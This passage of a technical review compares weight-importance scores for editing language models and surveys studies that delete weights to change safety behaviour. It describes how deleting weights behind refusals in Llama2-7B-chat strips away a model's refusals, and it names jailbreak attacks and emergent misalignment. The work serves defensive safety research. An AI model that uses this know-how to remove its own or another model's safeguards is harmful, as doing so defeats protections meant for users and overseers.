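Suppose two weights both equal 1, with $h_{11}=h_{22}=1$ and $h_{12}=0.9$, as when their inputs are strongly correlated. Optimal Brain Damage estimates that deleting either weight raises the loss by 0.5. Deleting both raises it by 1.9, nearly twice the sum of the two estimates. Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates an increase of 0.095 for deleting just one, because the other weight can rise from 1 to 1.9 and offset most of the effect.

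Wu and colleagues use this adjustment, with the pre-fine-tuning value in place of zero, to preserve performance on the customer's task. The loss determines what the adjustment preserves. If an editor computed the curvature on harmful answers, adjusting the remaining weights would restore the behaviour that the edit was meant to remove.

Curvature does not solve the problem of backups in general. The second-order formula is exact for $ab$, but $\min(1,a+b)$ is flat around $(1,1)$, so its slope and curvature there are both zero. No measurement at the present weights can detect a drop that begins further away.

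Computing $H$ is the larger obstacle, because for a model with 7 billion weights it has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. Gonon and colleagues estimate only the diagonal, from how the gradient changes along one random vector. For ResNet-18, which has 12 million weights, this took 51 to 155 milliseconds depending on the batch of images, compared with 3 milliseconds for magnitude and 32 for their path score. They prove that the exact Optimal Brain Damage score is invariant under rescaling but that this estimate is not. Computing the curvature of each layer's output separately, as SparseGPT does, is feasible, but the score then again takes no account of later layers.

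Computing the Shapley value exactly takes about a million evaluations for 20 items, and the number doubles with each further item. Lundstrom and colleagues therefore class it as computationally infeasible. For neurons or heads, one can estimate it by sampling a few orders, but in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, each order still requires 1,024 runs over the calibration set. Payne, Patrick and Fernandez, in *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*, describe an earlier method that estimates Shapley values for neurons with a bandit algorithm, which uses the results so far to decide where to sample next.

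Integrated gradients needs much less computation, since one backward pass gives the gradient for every weight. With the usual 20 to 300 steps, it takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as a signed score, regardless of the number of weights. But the result of Bilodeau and colleagues also applies to weights, so a complete and linear score can be misleading about the effects of small changes near the current weights.

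Payne and colleagues instead average the gradient over a set of inputs and over a ball of parameter values centred on the current one. Their method has no baseline or path, and the scores do not sum to any change in the output. The scores are also not invariant to rescaling the weights, because a ball of fixed radius allows a proportionally larger change to a small weight than to a large one. The main experiments used 32 inputs and 32 parameter samples, which makes 1,024 gradient calculations if each input is paired with each sample.

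To test the scores, they removed the same share of parameters from every layer except the last and compared the result with random removal, in effect a layer-matched control. On two image classifiers, the average gradient and its variance identified important parameters at all three radii tried. A third measure, the stability of the gradient's direction, identified important parameters at a large radius but unimportant ones at a small radius, so the meaning of this score depends on the radius.

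Payne and colleagues also computed scores on images of a single class and pruned by those scores. In two experiments, recognition of that class fell to zero while the overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed around 0.60. A safety editor would want the same effect on harmful answers, but Payne and colleagues picked these two experiments for being the most selective.

### The scores compared

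The table assumes exact calculation, a baseline of zero unless stated, and, for Wanda, a norm over all tokens. "Sensitivity" means that a weight gets a non-zero score if deleting it alone changes the output. "Rescaling" covers exchanges of scale but not rotations. A failure marked **R** can change which weights an editor selects, while one marked **S** only makes the scores unsuitable for adding.

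| Score | Dummy | Sensitivity | Rescaling | Linearity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Fails, **R** | Holds | Fails, **R** | Fails, **R** | Fails, **S** |
| Wanda, ranked within rows | Fails, **R** | Holds | Order holds, values fail, **S** | Fails, **R** | Fails, **S** |
| Wanda, ranked across rows | Fails, **R** | Holds | Fails, **R** | Fails, **R** | Fails, **S** |
| Path score of Gonon and colleagues | Fails, **R** | Holds | Holds | Fails, **R** | Fails, **S** |
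| Fisher score | Holds | Fails, **R** | Fails, **R** | Fails, **R** | Fails, **S** |
| SNIP | Holds | Fails, **R** | Holds | Fails, **R** | Fails, **S** |
| Signed score | Holds | Fails, **R** | Holds | Holds | Fails, **S** |
| Optimal Brain Damage | Holds | Fails, **R** | Holds if exact; cheap estimate fails, **R** | Holds | Fails, **S** |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | Holds in the limit | Fails, **R** | Holds | Fails, **R** | Fails, **S** |
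| Average gradient of Payne and colleagues | Holds | Fails, **R** | Fails, **R** | Holds | Fails, **S** |
| Integrated gradients over all weights | Holds | Fails, **R** | Holds if the baseline is rescaled too | Holds | Holds |
| Shapley value | Holds | Fails, **R** | Holds | Holds | Holds |

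## Can a score tell harmful behaviour from general ability?

An answer to a harmful request is mostly ordinary writing that needs grammar, facts and steps in a sensible order, so a weight can matter for the answer merely because it matters for all text. SNIP can rank such weights highly because the loss on a response is a sum over its tokens, so a weight's effects on separate tokens add up. Suppose one weight raises the log-probability of each of a response's 200 tokens by 0.01, for a total effect of 2. Another weight, the one an editor wants to find, tips the model towards complying instead of refusing, but it raises the log-probability of only two tokens, by 0.5 each. Its total effect is 1, so it ranks lower.

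Measuring causal contributions more accurately would not change this ranking, because deleting the general weight would make every answer less likely, including the harmful one.

### Sign and contrast

An editor can keep the sign of the score and compare scores on harmful text with scores on ordinary text. Four hypothetical weights show why either method alone is not enough. The first two columns of numbers are signed scores for the answer's log-probability, which are positive when the weight makes the answer more likely.

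| Weight | Harmful answer | Ordinary answer | SNIP score, harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Harm-only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Dual-purpose | 3 | 1 | 3 |

SNIP ranks the harm-only weight last, behind the refusal weight, whose deletion would make the harmful answer more likely. Keeping the sign of the score moves the refusal weight to the bottom but leaves the general weight above the harm-only one. If the editor instead ignores the sign and excludes the two weights that score highest on ordinary text, the refusal weight comes first. The harm-only weight comes first only if the editor both keeps the sign and excludes those two weights. However, the exclusion also leaves in place the dual-purpose weight, which contributes more to the harmful answer than any other.

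### Deleting the weights behind refusals

Wei and colleagues met the same problem in 2024 when they looked for the weights behind refusals, rather than harmful behaviour, in Llama2-7B-chat. They scored the weights on harmful requests paired with refusals, then tested each selection by deleting it. When they deleted the weights that Wanda or SNIP scored highest, the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six standard tasks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. The tasks all offer two or four possible answers, and guessing would score about 0.375, so the damaged model performed no better than guessing on average. The deletion still counted as a successful attack, because Wei and colleagues counted any response without the usual refusal phrases.

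Their remedy was set difference. Within each row of a matrix, let $S^s(q)$ be the top $q$ per cent of weights by score on the safety data, and $S^u(p)$ the top $p$ per cent by score on ordinary instructions. The selection is

$$S(p,q)=S^s(q)\setminus S^u(p),$$

that is, the weights in the first set that are not in the second. With suitable thresholds, fewer than 3% of the weights were enough to remove most refusals, and accuracy stayed above 0.5. That is far less damage, though not negligible. For the selections of between 1% and 3% that Wei and colleagues list, accuracy was 0.51 to 0.53, which is a quarter to a third of the way from the intact model down to guessing.

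They used only SNIP for set difference, because in early trials it did "slightly better than Wanda". They give no figures for those trials. A larger gap might seem likely, since Wanda ignores the model's output, but contrast repairs one of Wanda's faults. Let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the norms of input $j$ on the safety data and the ordinary data, and let $\tau_s$ and $\tau_u$ be the cutoffs in a given row. Set difference selects a weight if $|W_{ij}|a_j\ge\tau_s$ and $|W_{ij}|b_j<\tau_u$, which together require

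$$\frac{a_j}{b_j}>\frac{\tau_s}{\tau_u}.$$

The weight's magnitude cancels out. Weights on very large input features rank near the top in ordinary Wanda, but those features are large on both kinds of text, so most of these weights drop out. The remaining weights are on inputs that are unusually active during refusals. Contrast therefore makes Wanda more specific to the text, but the score still doesn't distinguish weights that promote refusal from weights that oppose it.

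Wei and colleagues also computed scores from only the opening words of refusals, such as "I am sorry". After set difference, the results were much the same as with whole responses. This fits the token arithmetic above, since set difference should already remove most of what the extra ordinary words contribute.

An attention head's ability to detect harmful requests turned out to be a poor guide to whether it causes refusals. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each head's activations to tell harmful from harmless requests, and more than half of the heads had an accuracy above 0.95. Yet deleting the heads with the most accurate classifiers removed fewer refusals, for the same loss of ability, than set difference did. *Tripwire* (2026) similarly argues that choosing neurons by the size of their weight in such a classifier does not separate safety-specific neurons from generally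 important ones, so editing them may remove useful ability without adding protection.

Another experiment shows that an unsigned score is easy to misread. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights that scored lowest on the safety data, Llama2-7B-chat became slightly more resistant to attacks. They infer that these weights may undermine safety, but a weight that strongly undermined refusals would have a large effect on their probability, so SNIP would rank it high. The gain must have come from something else, perhaps many tiny effects combined. It was also less consistent in the 13-billion-parameter version, where deleting the weights with the lowest Wanda scores made the model less resistant.

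### B-TAP step by step

Orgad and colleagues combine sign and contrast in a method they call B-TAP, for behaviour-targeted attribution and pruning. They look for the weights that produce harmful answers, not for those behind refusals. The method has four steps:

1. Collect harmful answers. A copy of the model with its refusals disabled answers 412 harmful requests.
2. Compute a signed score for every weight, averaged over these answers, and rank the weights by how strongly they promote them.
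3. Compute ordinary SNIP scores on 412 everyday instructions with their answers, and exclude the weights that score highest.
4. Set the highest-ranked remaining weights to zero, with no further training.

The third step drops the sign because protecting general ability means avoiding changes to ordinary answers in either direction. The second step keeps the sign, so its average favours weights that consistently promote harmful answers. If deleting a weight would make one harmful answer less likely and another more likely by the same amount, the signed average is zero, while SNIP gives the weight a high score.

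The format of the text can also lead the method to select the wrong weights. The scores worked much better on plain text than on text with the special markers that separate the turns of a conversation. Orgad and colleagues suspect that the markers led the method to select weights that process chat formatting.

They set the two thresholds separately for each model, using another 100 harmful requests and a trivia test. The final selections contained about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or up to about 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model.

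### What the edit removed

Orgad and colleagues measured harm with StrongREJECT, which automatically rates how willing and specific a harmful answer is from 0 to 1. The table gives ratings before and after the edit under three kinds of attack.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated request with role-playing instructions | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
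| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
| Long prompt of invented harmful exchanges | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

These results could partly reflect a greater readiness to refuse, so the hardest test disables refusals and gives the model the opening of a harmful answer to continue. On new requests, Llama's rating under this attack fell from 0.67 to 0.35. After editing, the smaller Qwen model was rated 0.13 and the larger 0.46. Both had been rated about 0.65 before editing on the requests used to set thresholds, so the larger model seems to have kept around two thirds of its capacity for harm. On those threshold-setting requests, the best settings had reduced its rating by 91% while lowering its trivia score by at most five points. Results on the requests used for tuning therefore make the edit look considerably more complete than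 it was.

Weights chosen using one type of harm also affected others. For example, Orgad and colleagues scored weights on requests for malware, after removing every request that overlapped with the category they would test. Deleting those weights substantially reduced the model's output of hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and nearly all other pairs of categories gave similar results. The method apparently found something that different harmful answers have in common.

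That common part does not cover every kind of misbehaviour. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad advice can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Deleting the harmful-answer weights before such fine-tuning only occasionally reduced this effect. When Orgad and colleagues instead chose which weights to delete using examples of the bad advice, the reduction was larger and more consistent, and the model still learned to give the bad advice it was trained on.

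### What it damaged

General ability fell slightly. Llama's accuracy on trivia questions dropped from 0.68 to 0.64, and its average on a set of language tasks dropped from 0.63 to 0.58. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost four points on each. Its answers to trivia questions stayed as coherent as before, while its answers to harmful requests became much less coherent. This is good evidence that the edit did not simply break the model.

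Behaviour closer to the target deteriorated far more. Orgad and colleagues asked the models harmless questions about personal finance, a subject on which developers also train models to refuse some requests. Llama's refusals rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models usually still answered, but the smaller one now apologised first in 73% of cases and the larger one in 46%. When asked to judge whether requests were harmful, Llama also misclassified 32% of harmless ones, up from 2%. Orgad and colleagues describe the ability to detect harm as largely preserved, which is fair for harmful requests but too favourable given these errors on harmless ones.

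The method makes such losses likely because its third step protects only what the everyday instructions exercise, and Orgad and colleagues had filtered out instructions related to safety. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found the same weakness when it applied B-TAP to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one. Deleting 1,000 weights reduced sycophancy and left standard benchmarks nearly unchanged, but the edited models also became less willing to correct a mistake when a reliable source pointed it out. The protected examples contained neutral questions and general instructions, but no corrections from reliable sources. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the loss because they also lack such corrections.

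### Would other weights have done as well?

Orgad and colleagues compared their selected weights with random weights matched in magnitude, drawing the same number from each matrix. Deleting the random weights changed neither harmful answers nor general ability, so the number and size of the deleted weights don't explain the effect of deleting the selected ones. But this test is easy to pass, because hardly any weights matter individually in models of this size, and almost any score that finds influential weights would outperform random selection.

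A second, more informative control keeps the selected weights and deletes the group ranked immediately below them. This also reduced harmful answers, but by less than deleting the selected weights did. The difference was largest under the strongest attack, and it was modest for Llama and pronounced for both Qwen models. For Llama, deleting the lower-ranked weights also damaged instruction-following more. The order near the top of the ranking therefore matters, unlike the order within layers in the tests of SNIP on untrained networks.

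In the third comparison, Orgad and colleagues used the same procedure to look for weights behind factual knowledge, scoring them on the models' answers to trivia questions. Deleting these weights lowered trivia accuracy and harmful answers roughly in proportion. Harmful answers therefore depend on general abilities much more than the reverse. Because the procedure could not isolate factual knowledge, its success with harmful answers is not a result it would produce for every target.

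### How much does the sign contribute?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the scores' sign. Orgad and colleagues state that using signed scores for deletion and unsigned scores for protection gave the best trade-off, but they publish no comparison with using unsigned scores for both.

The nearest thing to an ablation of the sign is an experiment on refusals. Using the same harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues deleted weights from the opposite end of the signed ranking, those that made the answers less likely. Llama's refusals of harmful requests fell from 85% to 6%, and those of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 100% to 4%. Trivia accuracy hardly changed. Deleting from the wrong end of the ranking therefore makes a model more dangerous instead of safer. SNIP ignores the sign, so it would place both groups of weights near the top of one list. An editor who deletes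 weights therefore needs the sign, though we don't know how many wrong weights an unsigned version of B-TAP would have picked.

A score with the correct sign can still select weights poorly. When Orgad and colleagues applied their standard procedure to examples of refusal, deleting the weights that most promoted those refusals did not properly remove the behaviour. One possible reason is saturation, since an aligned model is nearly certain of its own refusals.

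### Necessary for what?

Orgad and colleagues claim that the deleted weights are necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers. They are clearly not sufficient, since a model that keeps only these weights collapses. Even without them, though, the larger Qwen model still gave many harmful answers under the strongest attack, so they were necessary for at most part of the behaviour.

The fine-tuning results limit the claim further. After training on a small set of harmful examples, the edited models again produced harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues describe the behaviour as largely restored in the main text, but call the recovery partial in the appendix. Some of the restored answers had the form of harmful instructions without usable content, and a second model rated the answers as less useful to a malicious user than those of unedited models given the same training. Orgad and colleagues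 conclude that the edit damages how the models produce harmful answers but leaves most of the underlying knowledge. The edited weights were necessary for the way the models produced such answers at the time, but further training can create a different way to produce them.

Whether any score can separate harm from general ability also depends on the model. When trivia accuracy was allowed to fall by at most five points, B-TAP reduced harmful answers by 92% in the aligned version of Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 48% in the version from before safety training. In OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from successive stages of training, the reduction rose from 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 94.1% after the next stage, which trained the model on preferences between answers. The OLMo tests disabled refusals and allowed a loss of up to ten points. Results also varied with size in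 the Qwen family, where B-TAP could not separate harm from ability at 1.5 billion parameters and worked best at 14 and 32 billion.

These results don't show how well B-TAP would repair a customised model. Orgad and colleagues edited aligned models and then fine-tuned some of them, but a provider usually has to edit a model that fine-tuning has already damaged. If alignment makes harmful answers separable, damaging it could make them harder to separate.

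### Subtracting scores instead of excluding weights

Set difference treats contrast as a matter of yes or no. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, subtract one score from the other. They score weights by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output and passes it backwards. If output $i$ of a layer has the value $o_i=\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$ and has received relevance $R_i$, the share that goes through weight $W_{ij}$ is

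$$R_{ij}=\frac{W_{ij}x_j}{o_i}R_i .$$

In a plain ReLU network, $R_i/o_i$ equals the gradient of the final output with respect to $o_i$, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weight's relevance is therefore its signed score for that output. It depends on what later layers do with the signal, unlike a Wanda score. Transformers also contain attention, and Hatefi and colleagues use special rules for it.

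They average the relevance of each weight or neuron over general web text and over text that shows the unwanted behaviour, and compute

$$R^{\text{diff}}=R^{\text{general}}-R^{\text{unwanted}} .$$

Then they delete the items with the lowest values. In their main test on OPT-125M, a small language model, they used 93 prompts that had produced highly toxic replies. Deleting 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the layers they edited, clearly lowered average toxicity and left perplexity on ordinary text unchanged. Relevance did better here than Wanda or the gradient. Deleting about 7,000 individual weights also made the model repeat itself less.

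The toxicity result is weaker evidence than it looks. The published changes for individual replies come from the same 93 prompts used to compute the scores. Hatefi and colleagues also chose those prompts because the replies were extremely toxic, so almost any change to the model would probably have produced milder replies on average. This effect should also reduce toxicity when neurons are chosen by Wanda or the gradient, so the comparison between scores is more trustworthy than the overall reduction. A comparison with randomly selected neurons would have shown how much of the reduction came from this effect.

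In the same paper, deleting half of the weights of Llama-2-7B lowered average accuracy from 59.7% to 55.9% with Wanda and to 54.7% with relevance. Wanda was thus slightly better at finding weights the model could do without, but worse at finding those behind toxic text. Hatefi and colleagues observe that the distribution of Wanda scores hardly changes from one text to another and that the scores favour large weights and activations. This stability is convenient for compression, but if two texts produce nearly the same scores, subtracting one set from the other does little to separate the weights behind each text.

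Subtraction also requires the two sets of scores to be on the same scale. In the example with four weights, the differences between the harmful and ordinary scores are 0 for the general weight, 1 for the harm-only weight and 2 for the dual-purpose weight. If the harmful answers were three times as long and every score on them tripled, the general weight's difference would become 6 − 2 = 4, exceeding the harm-only weight's 3. Set difference uses only ranks, so its selection would stay the same. Relevance is less prone to this problem than most scores, because each layer passes on roughly the total it receives. Completeness is useful when subtracting scores from two sets of texts, though it does little for a ranking on one set.

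### Set difference as a rule

Set difference depends heavily on its two thresholds. Wei and colleagues list ten pairs of thresholds for Llama2-7B-chat that they consider among the best from a large search. Across these pairs, the success rate of plain harmful requests ranged from 0.06 to 0.92, and accuracy from 0.51 to 0.58. The rule therefore gives a range of possible sets of safety weights, and the researcher chooses among them by trying them out. Orgad and colleagues had to do the same, and excluded a share of weights ten times as large in Llama as in the larger Qwen model. *NeuroBreak* (2025) applies the rule to whole neurons, using one threshold to control how many safety neurons the selection covers and the other to control how strictly it leaves out general ones. It acknowledges that the result is therefore a list of priorities for intervention and not a full account of what affects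 safety.

The rule also discards many of the top safety weights. The sizes of the ten selections imply that the subtraction removed between 37% and 71% of them, compared with less than 10% if the two rankings had been unrelated. Other studies also find overlap. *LED-Merging* (2025) reports that the top fifth of neurons by SNIP score overlap substantially in most layers of Llama-3-8B models. *NeuronTune* (2025) compared much smaller sets using its own score and found only 64 to 104 shared neurons, depending on the cutoffs, but the number grew as either set got larger.

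Whether to exclude weights that ordinary answers also need depends on the edit. An editor who deletes weights has good reason to spare them, even if some harmful behaviour survives through them. For someone who wants to protect refusals during fine-tuning, excluding them is a mistake, because refusals need these weights too and freezing them does not directly harm ordinary answers. Protecting refusals means freezing all the weights at the top of the safety ranking, limited only by how many the customer's training needs to be able to change.

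A hard cutoff misses useful options for deletion too, because it protects a weight just above the line and lets the editor delete one just below it, however much each contributes to harm. The editor could instead limit the total damage to ordinary answers. If effects added up, the best choice would be to delete weights in order of their ratio of harmful to ordinary contribution, highest first, until the damage reached the limit. With a limit of 1, the editor in the four-weight example would delete the harm-only and dual-purpose weights, which lowers the harmful answer's log-probability by 4, compared with 1 for set difference. But the ratio becomes very large and unreliable when a weight's ordinary score is close to zero, as most are. Effects also often don't add up, so the editor would still have to measure the damage after the deletion.

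## Does changing the top-scored weights change the behaviour?

Two studies from 2026 tested importance scores by changing the weights at one end of a ranking and measuring the model's behaviour. Their results for Wanda seem to conflict. Eswar and colleagues found that it ranks the parts of a model little better than chance. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, found that disturbing its top-ranked weights weakens a model's safety much more than disturbing random ones. The two studies used Wanda differently, which probably explains much of the difference.

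### Deleting rows from both ends of a ranking

Eswar and colleagues deleted whole rows of weight matrices, not single weights, by setting each row and its bias to zero. This makes one output of the layer zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. They ranked the rows of all matrices together, about 377,000 rows in the smallest of five models and 3.5 million in the largest. They did not retrain the models after the deletions.

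They compared seven ways of ranking the rows. One was random and one used the average magnitude of a row's weights. The third was a version of Wanda that adds up the scores in a row,

$$s_i=\sum_j |W_{ij}|\cdot \mathrm{RMS}(X_j),$$

where RMS, the root mean square, measures the typical size of an input. The fourth, mean activation, was the average size of the row's output. The other three were layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), integrated gradients, and a consensus ranking that averages a row's positions under those two.

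For LRP, they passed relevance back from the next-token loss and scored each row by the share that reached its output.

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. LLaMA-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 10.6 on the test text. Its vocabulary contains about 128,000 tokens, so assigning them equal probability would give a perplexity of about 128,000, and anything higher is worse than random guessing.

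The table shows the effect of deleting 30% of this model's rows from either the top or the bottom of each ranking. The second column gives the rank correlation between scores from 8 texts and scores from 128. The last column is the logarithm of the ratio between the two perplexities, which equals the difference in average loss.

| Ranking | Rank stability | Perplexity, lowest 30% deleted | Perplexity, highest 30% deleted | Difference in loss |
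|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 | −0.2 |
| Magnitude | uses no text | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 0.7 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 1.0 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 1.9 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 | 9.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 | 9.6 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 | 10.1 |

Deleting the rows that Wanda ranked lowest destroyed the model, as did deleting random rows. Deleting the rows ranked lowest by the consensus ranking or by integrated gradients left it badly damaged but partly working. Average accuracy on eight tasks was 0.39 and 0.38 respectively, compared with 0.67 for the intact model and about 0.3 for the destroyed ones. Accuracy with LRP was also only 0.29, so the model was not usable despite its much lower perplexity.

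Wanda's ranking was the most stable but one of the least useful. Its stability comes largely from the formula. All rows of a matrix share the same inputs, and each row's score sums thousands of terms, so changing the text raises or lowers all the rows' scores by similar proportions. The rank correlation was again 0.9998 when Eswar and colleagues replaced Wikipedia text with general web text.

Eswar and colleagues also report that Wanda's ranking was inverted on two of the five models, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, because deleting the lowest-ranked rows did more damage than deleting the highest-ranked ones. The evidence for this is weaker, because on Qwen3-8B the difference in loss between the two deletions was −0.7 for Wanda but −1.2 for random rankings, which have no correct order to invert. A smaller deletion gives clearer evidence of a problem with Wanda's ranking. Deleting the 5% of rows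 that Wanda ranked lowest in LLaMA-3.1-8B raised perplexity to about 78,000, compared with 5,647 and 101 for two random sets of rows and 13 for the rows that integrated gradients ranked lowest.

### Was it the rows or the layers?

Ranking all rows together determines both how many rows to delete from each layer and which ones. To separate the two, Eswar and colleagues used layer-matched random rows as controls.

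Deleting random rows, but the same number from each layer as LRP, gave LLaMA-3.1-8B a perplexity of 459, which is better than the 830 from deleting the rows LRP ranked lowest. On Qwen3-8B, the control also did better, with 649 against 724 for LRP. LRP's large advantage over plain random deletion therefore came from its layer counts, and its choice of rows within layers added nothing. Integrated gradients chose rows well within layers. Its perplexity was 98 on LLaMA and 229 on Qwen, while its controls gave 1,301 and 3,239. The paper compares the controls only with the consensus ranking, so it misses this difference between the two methods. LRP's result resembles what Frankle and colleagues found when they shuffled pruning masks on untrained networks.

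There was no such control for Wanda, so we can't tell whether it selected the wrong rows within each layer or deleted too much from the wrong layers. Its scores rise towards the late layers, whereas those of LRP and integrated gradients are highest in the early and middle layers. Ranking by Wanda therefore deletes more from the early layers, which could ruin the model even if the order within each layer were sensible. Summing the scores in each row also inflates the totals of longer rows. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, rows of the last matrix in each feed-forward layer have 14,336 inputs, while rows of the other matrices have 4,096. If all weights and inputs were the same size, the longer rows would have totals 3.5 times as large.

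The original Wanda method compares weights only within a row and removes the same share from every row, so no output disappears. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B this way, perplexity rose only from 5.68 to 7.26. When they ranked weights across each whole matrix instead, it rose to 7.95. Comparing weights across rows within a matrix therefore did little harm. The more likely causes of the collapse in the row audit are the deletion of whole outputs and the pooling of different kinds of matrix. The audit is strong evidence against using Wanda to rank rows across a model, but it provides little evidence about how well Wanda ranks weights within a row.

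One of the five models gave the opposite result. On Gemma-3-12B, deleting the tenth of rows with the lowest Wanda scores left perplexity at 19.0, the same as in the intact model, while deleting the lowest tenth by integrated gradients raised it to 57. This may be because Gemma also accepts images. The audit counted 499 matrices in this model, far more than seven for each of its 38 listed blocks, so the pool may have included an image encoder that plain text never activates. Wanda would score such rows zero, and deleting them would not affect perplexity on text. Once the deletions reached 15%, perplexity rose to about 15,000.

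### Is the damage only distribution shift?

The objection that deletion tests feed a model unfamiliar inputs also applies to zeroing rows. Eswar and colleagues reply that they delete the same number of rows from both ends of a ranking, so any general disruption cancels when they subtract one perplexity from the other. But it cancels only if it adds the same amount to both perplexities. It may not, because perplexity is an exponential of the loss, and two equally large sets of rows may disturb the later layers to very different degrees.

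They also argue that random deletions show a difference near zero or below it. At 30% the difference was negative on four of the five models, reaching about −3 billion on Gemma. A measure this noisy is a poor baseline for small differences, but the results for integrated gradients on LLaMA are far too large for noise to explain. The general shock is also severe, since random deletions alone raised LLaMA's perplexity from 10.6 to 762,286.

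Their better arguments come from a second experiment, in which deleting rows made a model refuse harmful requests while it still wrote fluently and answered similar harmless ones. A model that was merely broken would not do that. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) uses a gentler intervention. It replaces the activations of selected safety neurons with their average values, which keeps the inputs to later layers closer to normal, and does the same to a random set of equal size for comparison. Masking the safety neurons this way still raised attack success more than masking the random set.

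This objection matters if the aim is to learn which rows the intact model relied on, because an effect caused by strange inputs would be misleading. It matters less to an editor who plans to zero those rows anyway. The edit will produce the whole effect, including the part caused by strange inputs, and the editor needs to know how large it is.

### Making a model refuse more

In the second experiment, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that push a model towards complying with harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they took the average logit of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted the average logit of tokens that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They used LRP or integrated gradients to give each row a signed score for this difference, then kept the negative scores, which belong to rows that favour compliance.

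They computed these scores on 64 pairs of harmful and similar harmless prompts and turned them into percentile ranks within each layer. The final score for row $i$ was

$$S_i=r(C_i^{\text{harmful}})-r(C_i^{\text{harmless}})-\lambda\,r(G_i).$$

Here $r$ is the rank, $C_i$ is how strongly the row favours compliance, $G_i$ is the row's importance for predicting ordinary text, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect rows with high $G_i$. Because the formula subtracts ranks, $C_i$ and $G_i$ need not be on the same scale. The rows with the highest $S_i$ were then deleted.

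On the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, refusals of hateful requests rose from 48.8% to 82.4% when LRP was used to choose which weights to edit, and to 84.4% with integrated gradients. For requests about crime, the edited models refused 90.8% and 83.8% respectively. Refusals of the matching harmless prompts stayed at or below 8%. Using mean activation instead lowered refusals of hateful requests to 12.4%. Eswar and colleagues explain that mean activation selects very active rows regardless of direction, including some that support refusing. With mean activation, only about 0.01% of rows differed strongly between harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 5.8% with LRP.

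They did not test Wanda here. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with mean activation across all rows of LLaMA-3.1-8B, so it might well fail in the same way, but a correlation isn't enough to infer that safely. The gap matters because researchers still use Wanda scores to choose which weights to edit for safety. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) selects safety-specific weights by Wanda score and set difference.

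Eswar and colleagues again used layer-matched controls to test whether the choice of rows mattered. For each kind of harmful request, they drew three random sets with the same number of rows in each layer as LRP's selection. The figures are the shares of harmful requests refused in a new evaluation, which differs slightly from the one above.

| Kind of request | LRP's rows deleted | Random rows deleted, same layers | Gain |
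|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.814 | 0.274 | 0.540 |
| Crime | 0.926 | 0.264 | 0.662 |
| Adult | 0.498 | 0.043 | 0.455 |
| Medical | 0.768 | 0.003 | 0.765 |
| Legal | 0.560 | 0.005 | 0.555 |

The gains of 0.46 to 0.77 show that layer counts alone do not produce refusals, in contrast to the result for LRP on ordinary text. But they overstate the edit's effect, because the random deletions removed refusals the model already had. The gain on hateful requests was about 0.33 relative to the unedited model, compared with 0.54 relative to random deletion.

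The medical and legal gains are even less informative, though the medical gain is the largest. Those edits deleted a tenth of the rows. Deleting a random tenth from the base version of the same model raised perplexity to about 40,000, and a model in that state cannot write coherent text, including refusals. Eswar and colleagues report no perplexity for the matched controls, but the near-zero refusal rates are what one would expect from broken models. The other three edits provide better evidence because they deleted at most 2% of the rows.

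Similar controls now appear in other work on safety neurons. *ACTR* (2026), which studies safety in models that reason before answering, masks control neurons matched by number and layer. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), 50 random neurons from the same layers as 50 identified safety neurons changed the measured logit gap by only 0.2%. This rules out layer depth as the explanation for the safety neurons' effect, but exceeding a control that has almost no effect is a weak test, as it was for B-TAP.

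### Different rows, similar refusals

Changing the rows ranked highest by either LRP or integrated gradients increased refusals, but the two methods' top rows rarely overlapped. Of the rows in either method's top 1%, only 3 to 6% were in both, compared with about 0.5% for two random selections of the same size. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows are sufficient to increase refusals and that none of them is *the* mechanism of refusal. They don't claim that any set is necessary.

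Integrated gradients did better than the other method in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller LLaMA models, but the two methods split the comparisons about evenly on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Because success on one model is a poor guide to success on another, an editor has to test the scores on the model being edited.

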